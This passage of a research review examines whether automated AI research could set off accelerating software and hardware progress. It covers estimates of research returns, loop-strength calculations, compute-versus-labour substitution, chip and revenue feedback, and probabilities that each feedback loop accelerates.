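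The capability estimate of 3.45 is less secure than it looks. The exponent of 1.31 rests on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours, while research projects can last months. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, the exponent falls to 0.52 and the returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 with the original exponent has nearly the same effect on the returns. With both changes, the returns are only about 0.5. There is no direct estimate of σ. The closest evidence is in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), whose two estimates of how well labour and research compute replace each other support opposite conclusions.

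The model includes inference compute but not experimental or training compute, so a shortage of chips for testing ideas could stop an acceleration that is possible in the model. The model may also underestimate progress. If AI became much better than any person at choosing what to investigate, this would count only as higher efficiency on that task, although better choices might speed up everything else.

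### How strong the loop is now

Tadepalli's condition describes where growth is heading if past trends continue. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the loop at present. They avoid specifying how people, AI and compute combine in research and ask only how strongly each step in the loop responds to the one before. Economists call such a response an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

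returns to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They use a value of about 1 for the returns to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year (ln 3 / ln 3 = 1).

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Across past models, the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), which is equivalent to 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equal increase in compute would.

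The remaining number is how much research effort one more index point brings, and they have almost no direct evidence for it. They therefore calculate how large it must be:

1 × 6.5 × x > 1, so x > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each extra point must increase research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

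For a rough comparison, the index rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff have since reported in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no speed-up at the start, the gain per point is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%. The loop then has a strength of about 0.56, a little over half the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold speed-up over the same 16 points.

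### Changing the inputs

The table recalculates the strength of the loop with one input changed at a time.

| Change | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| The true speed-up is twofold, not fourfold | 0.28 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 0.38 |
| Capability rises by 5 points, not 6.5, for each *e*-fold gain | 0.43 |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |

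Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes only how much faster people do their own work, while research needs experiments as well as labour. The comparison also mixes models, since the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points end at Claude Opus 4.8.

The value of 6.5 comes from comparing models that differ in more than their compute. Newer models usually have better algorithms too, so unless the comparison separates the two, the estimated effect of compute includes some of the effect of algorithms. Better algorithms might also raise capability less than extra compute does if their benefit depends on ever larger training runs.

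Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The choice of scale doesn't affect the calculation, because if every point were half as large, the 6.5 would double, the gain in research effort per point would halve, and the product would stay the same. Using one number to represent research ability is a more serious problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method and acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that no single number can cleanly capture what a model can do. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Epoch's score for Claude Fable 5.1 is lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167.

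The loop's strength exceeds 1 only in the last row of the table, which assumes that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list that rate among their estimates, and it lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point. But it fits badly with the value of 6.5 points for each *e*-fold gain. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 to 16 points on the published one. At 6.5 points per *e*-fold gain, the index would rise 17 points a year if algorithms improved threefold and compute grew 4.5-fold, which is close to the observed rate. With tenfold algorithmic progress, it would rise 25 points. So if algorithms do improve tenfold a year, each *e*-fold gain must raise the index by less than 6.5 points. Adjusting for that lowers the loop's strength to about 0.7.

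Another estimate of the gain in research effort per index point comes from older studies of the trade-off between training and inference, which imply that one point is worth as much as running 16 to 35% more AI researchers. How much that helps depends on how much AI labour contributes to research, which Cunningham and colleagues measure by its share of research spending. If the gain is 35%, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, while at 16% even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Companies don't publish this share. It was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal AI coding's share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

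These estimates suggest that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, but they are averages over more than a year. If the first 8 of the 16 points brought a 1.2-fold speed-up and the next 8 brought the rest, the later gain would be about 0.15 per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

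The calculation counts the benefit of more capable models but not the benefit of running more of them on the same chips. An appendix to the paper adds this second benefit, which could raise the loop's strength from slightly below 1 to above 1. This effect seems weak so far, because agents working on a small training problem made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending.

Two of the nine authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say the effect of capability on research is the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate is compatible with Tadepalli's, because a loop too weak to sustain itself today could still become self-sustaining as AI takes over more tasks.

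### Growth spurts

A loop's strength may not stay above 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to speed up for a while and then stall, because AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others.

Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of compute, 50 for each of two processes, and that AI can improve only one of them. Each time AI halves the compute that process needs, the total falls, from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and then to about 56. Overall efficiency rises by 33%, then 20%, then 11%. It can never more than double from its starting level, however fast AI improves the one process, because the other still needs 50 units.

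Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip are 50% efficient, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. AI will probably help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. A new model architecture is much harder to judge, since researchers may have to train large models to find out whether it works.

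*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. Adding more robots of the same height soon stops helping because they run out of apples they can reach. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) similarly finds that, for most tasks, an agent is either cheaper than a person or can't do the task at all. A company can therefore solve many problems cheaply with agents, but spending more on them soon stops helping.

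A new model may find improvements that earlier models could not, and so start another burst of progress. A series of such bursts could look like steady exponential growth over several years, but only if each new model made possible enough new improvements to replace those already made.

### Narrow and broad capability

The software loop requires only that AI be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capability, which is useful for improving algorithms, from *broad* capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate includes only narrow capability. Progress in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check could therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness in most jobs grew no faster than before.

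For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep raising it. They could raise it less if other kinds of work need data that AI companies don't have. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, so AI might surpass human researchers at improving code long before it could replace a manager or a designer.

Tests at Epoch AI, which publishes the index, suggest that such a gap exists. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested six models, including the top two on the index, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Planning research is close to what AI researchers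 do, so weaknesses of this kind could also slow the software loop.

Whether narrow progress would turn into broad progress depends partly on how AI learns. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that it is impossible to become good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most things. It adds that learning more from each example would not help, because in most cases the relevant data does not exist. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, however, that a narrow system might discover how to build models that learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. Such models could collect the missing experience on the job, but for much of the economy only as fast as the work takes place.

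## Theory: how a growing supply of chips and money changes the result

The models so far keep the number of chips fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does so because the explosion people worry about would be fast, and new chips are unlikely to become part of the feedback that quickly. But over several years, companies add many chips. Progress can then stay exponential even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself.

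### How chip growth drives algorithmic progress

After full automation, the AI workforce is C · A, the compute for running AI researchers multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose C grows at a constant rate g_C, and write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency. If both rates are in doublings per year, the workforce grows at g_C + g_A. Efficiency doubles *r* times each time the workforce doubles, so steady growth requires:

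g_A = r · (g_C + g_A)

Solving for g_A gives:

g_A = g_C · r / (1 − r)

The automated equation leads to the same result. In it, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). This rate stays constant only if the rise in C^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(λ−β), so λ · g_C must equal (β−λ) · g_A. Dividing by β and rearranging gives the formula above.

The formula applies when *r* is below 1. If efficiency grows faster than the rate it gives, growth slows down because research gets harder faster than the workforce expands, and if efficiency grows more slowly, growth speeds up. Any *r* between 0 and 1 therefore leads to exponential growth for as long as the chip supply keeps multiplying, whereas with a fixed supply *r* must be exactly 1.

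When *r* is 0.5, r/(1−r) is 1, so efficiency grows as fast as the chip supply. If chips double every year, efficiency doubles too, and the workforce quadruples. Quadrupling the workforce means doubling it twice, which is enough at this *r* to double efficiency again.

The table starts from this situation, with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and changes the growth of the chip supply in year 0.

| Chip supply from year 0 | Efficiency in year 0 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Growth in the tenth year |
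|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Doubles every two years | 1 | 3.3 | 14 | 106 | 47% |
| Stops growing | 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 20 | 18% |

Halving the growth rate of the chip supply gradually halves the growth rate of efficiency. After four years efficiency doubles every 18 months, and the doubling time continues to rise slowly toward 24 months. If the chip supply stops growing, efficiency grows as a power of time instead of exponentially. The power is 1/(β−λ), which is 2 in this example. Ord cites this quadratic growth as a case between linear and exponential.

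Model capabilities would differ more between rows than the table shows, because companies also use chips for training. If training compute grows along with the chip supply, effective compute rises about a million-fold in ten years in the top row, 3,400-fold in the middle row and 20-fold in the bottom row.

Exponential growth can also be extremely fast. If chips double every year, efficiency eventually doubles once every three years at an *r* of 0.25, three times a year at 0.75 and nine times a year at 0.9. Reaching such a rate takes time. With *r* and λ both at 0.9, a company whose efficiency was doubling once a year would need more than three years to get halfway to nine doublings a year, and by then its software would be about 300 times as efficient as when it started.

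If *r* is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially on a fixed chip supply, and its growth rate rises if the chip supply grows. The growth rate is proportional to C^λ, so if λ is 1 and chips double every year, the growth rate also doubles every year. Ord describes this kind of growth as faster than exponential but without an asymptote. If *r* is above 1, software progress accelerates even on fixed chips, and extra chips only make the acceleration happen sooner.

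All of this assumes that the extra AI researchers have something useful to do. In the example with an *r* of 0.5, the workforce quadruples every year. If the number who can usefully work at once only doubles each year, which is the kind of ceiling Trammell proposes, efficiency grows by 41% a year instead of 100%. Adding chips to run even more researchers would not raise that rate.

### When experiments need chips too

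Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A simple way to include this is to give experiments a weight *a* in research effort:

research effort = (experimental compute)^a × (AI labour)^(1−a)

Suppose a company divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers in fixed proportions. Both then grow with the chip supply, but better algorithms multiply only the AI labour. (If better algorithms also made experiments cheaper, the effective weight of experiments would be smaller.) Research effort grows at g_C + (1−a) · g_A, and the formula becomes:

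g_A = g_C · r / (1 − r(1−a))

Progress now accelerates on fixed chips only if *r*(1−*a*) is above 1, which is a much harder condition to meet. With an *r* of 1.2, the weight of experiments must be below about 17%, and with an *r* of 2 it must be below 50%. If *r* is 1.2 and experiments have a weight of 50%, efficiency doubles three times for each doubling of the chip supply. Growth in efficiency then fades if the chip supply stops growing.

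In the extreme case, experiments are the only input that matters, so *a* is 1 and efficiency grows at r · g_C. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this case in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Because training compute slows down along with experimental compute, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They expect the adjustment to take only months, since compute has been growing so fast. Adding human researchers to the model doesn't change the result if hiring slows at the same rate as compute. But the model rules out a software explosion by assumption, as they point out, so its results are not evidence against one.

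The formula with *a* is also optimistic in multiplying the two inputs together. This sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu argue that an explosion requires labour to replace compute easily. If the elasticity is below 1, AI labour eventually becomes so plentiful that only the number of experiments matters, and g_A falls towards r · g_C whatever the value of *a*. Even with an *r* well above 1, progress would then settle into exponential growth tied to the chip supply.

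Chips can limit the value of a better algorithm as well as the speed of finding it. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme version of scale-dependent improvement, in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but they wouldn't improve the models until the company had more training compute.

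Cunningham and colleagues also caution that researchers may have found mostly methods that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### When AI pays for its own chips

In the formulas above, chip growth comes from outside. In the chip production loop it depends on how much money AI brings in. Suppose a company spends a constant share of its revenue on chips and their price doesn't change, so that its chip supply eventually grows as fast as its revenue. Suppose also that revenue doubles *e* times each time effective compute doubles. Leaving experiments aside, write G for the growth rate of effective compute, which is also the growth rate of the AI workforce if the company divides its chips in fixed proportions.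 Then:

g_A = r · G

g_C = e · G

Effective compute is efficiency multiplied by chips, so its growth rate G is the sum of their growth rates, or (r + e) · G. Growth can continue at a constant rate only if r + e is exactly 1. It accelerates if the sum is larger and fades if the sum is smaller.

The two loops can sustain progress together even if neither could alone. If *r* is 0.5, software progress fades when the supply of chips is fixed. But if doubling effective compute also raises revenue by 52%, *e* is 0.6 and *r* + *e* is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

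A constant chip price is realistic for a single company, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but not for a whole industry that can't get many more chips until new factories are built. If doubling its spending gets the industry only 50% more chips, the contribution from revenue falls from 0.6 to 0.35. The sum is then 0.85, so growth fades.

Cunningham and colleagues include more links in their own condition, which lets revenue pay for training compute, experiments, AI researchers and data. A sufficiently strong loop through training compute or data could accelerate progress by itself. But the condition depends on five more elasticities, and there is little direct evidence on how much a more capable model raises economic output. They calibrate only the model without economic loops, partly because those loops would be slower.

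### A model of the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Its model covers software research, hardware research, research on other technology, and the production of goods and services. AI does some share *f* of the tasks in each.

The feedback runs through two channels. In the technological channel, progress in one field makes research in the others more productive, as when better chips run more AI researchers, who then improve software. In the economic channel, higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if:

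f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The subscripts stand for production (Y), software (S), hardware (H) and other technology (A, which here does not mean algorithmic efficiency). Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in its field. The condition has no separate term for duplicated effort, so the returns to research in each field are 1/β. α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings.

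Each term shows how much one kind of work adds to AI labour when AI labour doubles. In hardware, β is 0.2, so doubling research effort doubles chip performance five times. If AI does 10% of hardware research, doubling AI labour raises research effort by a tenth of a doubling, and therefore chip performance by half a doubling. The term for other technology includes 1−α because higher output also pays for more machines, which raise output further.

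| Kind of work | β | Contribution if AI does every task |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | none | 1 |
| Software research | about 1 | about 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| Research on other technology | 3.1 | about 0.5, if α is one third |

The contributions add up to about 7.5. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, that share must exceed 1/7.5, or about 13%, for growth to become explosive. The threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%, if AI does tasks only in software and hardware research, and to 1/5, or 20%, if it does them only in hardware research.

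Automating software research alone brings the sum to 1 only when AI does every task. This is the same threshold as in the fixed-chip model, since a β of 1 corresponds to an *r* of 1. A little automation anywhere else would raise the sum above 1, and slightly lower returns in software would lower it below 1.

These thresholds are surprisingly low, but passing one doesn't make growth fast. If AI did 21% of hardware research and nothing else, the sum would be 1.05, and growth would accelerate very slowly at first. The thresholds also depend heavily on the returns to hardware research. If doubling hardware research doubled chip performance three times instead of five, the threshold for hardware alone would rise from 20% to 33%, and the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 18%.

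Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors, it reaches a singularity within six years. In the condition above, the terms for this scenario add up to about 1.32: 1 from software, 0.25 from hardware, 0.05 from production and 0.02 from other technology. Hardware accounts for most of the excess over the threshold of 1, but the result depends even more on software. If β_S is 1.5, software contributes 0.67 and the sum drops to 0.99, just below the threshold.

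### Bottlenecks, electricity and construction time

The baseline model lets inputs replace each other too freely, so its thresholds can't be taken at face value. Suppose AI does 5% of the tasks in a sector and people do the other 95%. In the baseline, each millionfold increase in AI labour doubles the sector's output, without limit. With the elasticity of 0.61 that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses, even unlimited AI labour could raise output only about 14% above what the people would produce without AI.

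Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. This is reasonable, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion for AI research. But this condition is more demanding than the original one. Automating a fixed 13% or 20% of tasks is no longer enough, because the share left to humans must keep shrinking fast enough.

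The model's diagram of feedback loops leaves out electricity, which matters because companies can't turn money into computation without power. Suppose the electricity available for AI doubles every two years, however much companies offer for it, and the computation from each unit of electricity also doubles every two years. Computation then doubles every year and no faster. The first formula in this section applies again, with the power supply setting g_C. If *r* is 0.5, the result is steady exponential progress, even if AI earns enough to pay for many more chips.

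The time needed to build factories mainly casts doubt on the six-year date. If an expansion takes three years from the decision to the first chips, only two rounds fit into six years, and the second delivers its first chips at the end. Better chip designs have to wait for the factories too. Ord's argument about generation times implies that a feedback loop can't produce an asymptote if each round takes some minimum time. Within six years, hardware and investment could speed up progress a good deal, but the singularity would have to come from software, which is only a borderline case by itself.

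### The odds for each loop

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives rough probabilities that each feedback loop would be strong enough to accelerate progress once AI has taken over all the work in that loop.

| Feedback loops | Returns | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1, possibly slightly higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
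| Chip production | above 1 | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | sum of the two | about 75% |
| All three | sum of the three | about 90% |

For chip technology, Forethought starts with historical returns of about 5, equivalent to a β of 0.2. It lowers this to 3 because human thinking is perhaps only 60% of what goes into hardware research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models to be trained. It then reduces the estimate to about 4 because the easy improvements are running out, and takes off a little more because some experts think current chip technology is near its fundamental limits. These adjustments are guesses, and a probability of only 65% seems cautious enough for returns this high.

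The 80% for chip production assumes robots that can build chip factories without human labour. Twice as many robots could then build twice as many new robots, and any improvement in the robots would push the returns above 1. Scarce raw materials could reduce the returns, although Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for this in the past. Robots that replace all human labour in building chip factories are a stronger requirement than a company spending its revenue on chips, which already happens.

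Human population growth is a historical precedent for this kind of loop. For most of history, higher output fed more people, and the larger population found better ways to produce food. The population took about 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, and the next doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The acceleration ended when richer families began to have fewer children, so population no longer grew in proportion to output. An AI loop would similarly need companies to keep turning higher output into more chips.

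If the loops were independent, a 50% chance for software and a 65% chance for chip technology would give at least an 82% chance that one of them was strong enough, and adding chip production would raise this to more than 96%. Forethought's figures are lower, at 75% and 90%, because the same problem could weaken several loops at once. For example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence did little to help research.

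Forethought based its estimates on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the four economists behind the model of the whole economy, so the two sources largely share a foundation. Forethought also left out regulation and other human constraints, and expects that including them would lower the probability of acceleration.

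## Historical data: the returns to research and whether labour can replace compute

Software progress can keep speeding up on a fixed number of chips only if *r* is high enough and extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists and AI forecasters have tried to estimate both from past data.

### How to estimate *r*

With Jones's equation, researchers can estimate *r* from two past growth rates:

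*r* = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If efficiency triples in a year (1.58 doublings) while research effort doubles, *r* is 1.58.

The ratio is exact only if efficiency has been growing at a constant rate. It underestimates the true *r* when progress is speeding up, because efficiency growth has not yet caught up with the growth in research effort, and overestimates it when progress is slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable assumption for the past, but not for a period in which AI changes the pace of research. The ratio also doesn't give λ and β separately, and the speed of any acceleration depends on the difference between them.

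Research effort is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth rates of human staff, experimental compute and the inference compute that AI researchers use, weighted by spending on each. Most estimates count people or papers instead, because companies publish little about their spending.

### Evidence from outside AI

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, compared technological progress with spending on research. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it took more and more research to sustain the same rate of progress. The paper estimated an *r* of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis. At 0.32, research effort has to grow almost ninefold each time productivity doubles. For chips, the usual estimate of *r* is about 5, which means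 research effort has to grow only 15% for each doubling of performance.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI looked for evidence closer to AI research. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how many Elo points each improvement adds. They converted these points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same gain, and used the number of tests as the measure of research effort. They estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12. If AI research resembled chess programming, progress would probably fade after full automation, although an *r* above 1 remains possible.

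Tests use computing time, so this figure is closer to a return on experiments than to a return on labour. It doesn't show how much faster Stockfish would have improved if its developers had thought harder about which changes to test.

The same researchers estimated *r* for four other kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), programs that solve logical puzzles, and programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints. They measured research effort by how many people published in each field. All four median estimates were above 1, but not significantly. For each field they had only an average rate of progress over several years, so they couldn't check whether the equation fits. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess result more weight and does not see strong evidence that software could accelerate by itself.

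### Estimates for AI research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought collected measurements of how fast AI software becomes more efficient. They vary a great deal:

| Kind of software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Translation, training | 4 and 6 months, in two analyses |
| Playing Go, training | 4 months |
| Playing the video game Dota, training | 25 days |
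| Language models, training, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% range 5 to 14) |
| Language models, cost of running, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models. They consider the 8-month estimate too slow because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and the 3.6-month estimate too fast because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on about six months. They then compare this kind of progress with the growth in the number of researchers and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which means an *r* above 1.

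With a doubling time of six months, *r* is above 1 as long as research effort grows less than fourfold a year. If effort grew 2.4-fold a year, as staff at leading companies recently did, *r* would be about 1.6. But the range of doubling times for language models, 5 to 14 months, would put *r* anywhere from 1.9 down to 0.7, even if the effort figure were exactly right.

*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% ranges are wide, and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The other two are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

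Chan and colleagues used these results to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. They averaged the central estimates for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They started from an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months. If *r* stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than they constrain either number alone. If so, *r* may be right while the predicted acceleration is too fast. With the same ratio, the 17 months become about 23 if λ is 1 and about 32 if λ is 0.7.

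### What the measures miss

Paper counts are a weak measure of research effort. Many people who train models for AI companies publish nothing, and the boundaries between fields are arbitrary. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses connections that let information skip layers, an idea that owes much to computer vision research. Counting only language papers would miss that research, but adding all vision papers would mostly add work that has nothing to do with language models.

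Leaving out some research effort biases an estimate of *r* only if that effort grows at a different rate from the rest. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, estimates that count only company research overstate the growth of effort and make *r* too low. But university discoveries may contribute less than we would expect from their number, since it is unclear whether they work in models as large as those the companies train.

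The estimates also leave out data quality. If companies train a better model on better text and exercises, the estimates treat the whole gain as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge arguing that data accounts for most algorithmic progress. If that is right, and AI researchers can't produce better data as easily as better code, *r* could be lower for the software loop. Some gains, such as those from filtering out bad text, may also be available only once. But AI systems already help to produce data, so progress through data could be part of the loop too.

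Chan and colleagues add that efficiency and compute grew together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. If much of the measured progress came from scale-dependent improvements, an *r* estimated from these years is too high for a future with a fixed number of chips.

Other omissions make *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements to finished models and the tools around them. Like the standard equation, they also treat a better model as more researchers, which may understate the value of smarter researchers. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so *r* could be lower if progress were measured by intelligence.

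Nobody knows the size of these errors, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published ranges. Newer data will not necessarily reduce this uncertainty, because AI agents do a growing share of the work and counts of employees or authors leave them out.

### Giving compute its weight

Paper counts also don't show how much progress depends on people and how much on experiments, so Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Each year, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold (1.3 in natural logarithms) and its staff 2.3-fold (0.85), while the efficiency of language models grew threefold (1.1).

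To combine staff and compute, they need a weight for each. In a competitive market, a company that spends its money well will spend on each input in proportion to its contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute 59% of the weight. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a wider range of research costs, raises this to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the middle of the range, about two-thirds:

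growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

*r* = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This is close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, but it hardly confirms it, since both rest on similar figures.

The weight of compute matters even more after full automation. As in the earlier formula with a weight *a* for experiments, software progress then accelerates on a fixed number of chips only if *r*(1−*a*) is above 1. With *a* at two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill conclude, this effective return is only about a third of *r*, which brings all their central estimates below 1:

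| Estimate of *r* | Compute has 59% of the weight | Two-thirds | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, lowest central value from paper counts | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.9, central value for language models | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 3.2, top of the range for language models | 1.31 | 1.07 | 0.80 |

For OpenAI, the effective return falls from 0.96 to about 0.32. At that value, software progress would fade quickly without more chips.

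Like that formula, the cut assumes that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is exactly 1 and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute an experiment needs.

### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using yearly data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee if compute can easily replace labour, but hardly any more if the two must be used together. When wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ.

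The total-compute model takes staff and research compute as inputs. Its estimate of σ is 2.58, meaning that compute per employee was about six times as high when wages doubled relative to the price of compute. That would make labour and compute good substitutes, so a company with plenty of automated researchers could accelerate progress without adding chips if *r* were above 1.

Their frontier-experiments model counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its latest models. If a company's research compute and training compute both grow 100-fold, it has 100 times as much to work with in the total-compute model, but in the frontier-experiments model it can run only as many experiments as before, because each one uses 100 times as much compute. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on these increasingly expensive experiments, which suggests that they could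 not do without them. The model gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

If σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

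They repeated the estimates with different parts of the data:

| Data | σ, total compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu say the pattern is the same throughout, but the last row is an exception. Its σ of 0.89 is below 1, so compute would eventually limit progress even in the total-compute model. The conclusion that labour can replace compute therefore depends partly on how one calculates chip prices.

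The frontier-experiments model has a more serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third as large as training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, although the model is meant to estimate how companies adjusted that number. The estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time, though a constant ratio other than one third would do no harm. Even the 2024 ratio is in doubt, since a later estimate is that experiments made up about 90% of OpenAI's research compute.

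The total-compute model is based on better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the growth of training runs should not change the result, and doing so changes the result completely. There are too few observations, from only four companies, to choose between the models.

The data also come from a period when companies were adding compute faster than people. Full automation would do the reverse, greatly increasing AI labour while compute stayed about the same. A company that copes well with few researchers per chip would not necessarily make good use of a very large number of them.

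### Do experiments have to grow?

The two models differ on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose researchers can learn what they need from AI models of a fixed level of ability. When algorithms become twice as efficient, each experiment needs half the compute, so the same chips support twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, regardless of how well one input can replace the other (σ).

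If experiments have to stay near the frontier, better algorithms don't let the company run more of them, because the algorithms improve the main training run by the same proportion as the experiments. The company could hold the ability of its largest model fixed for a while and run more experiments at that level, but that would delay the more capable models that the research is for.

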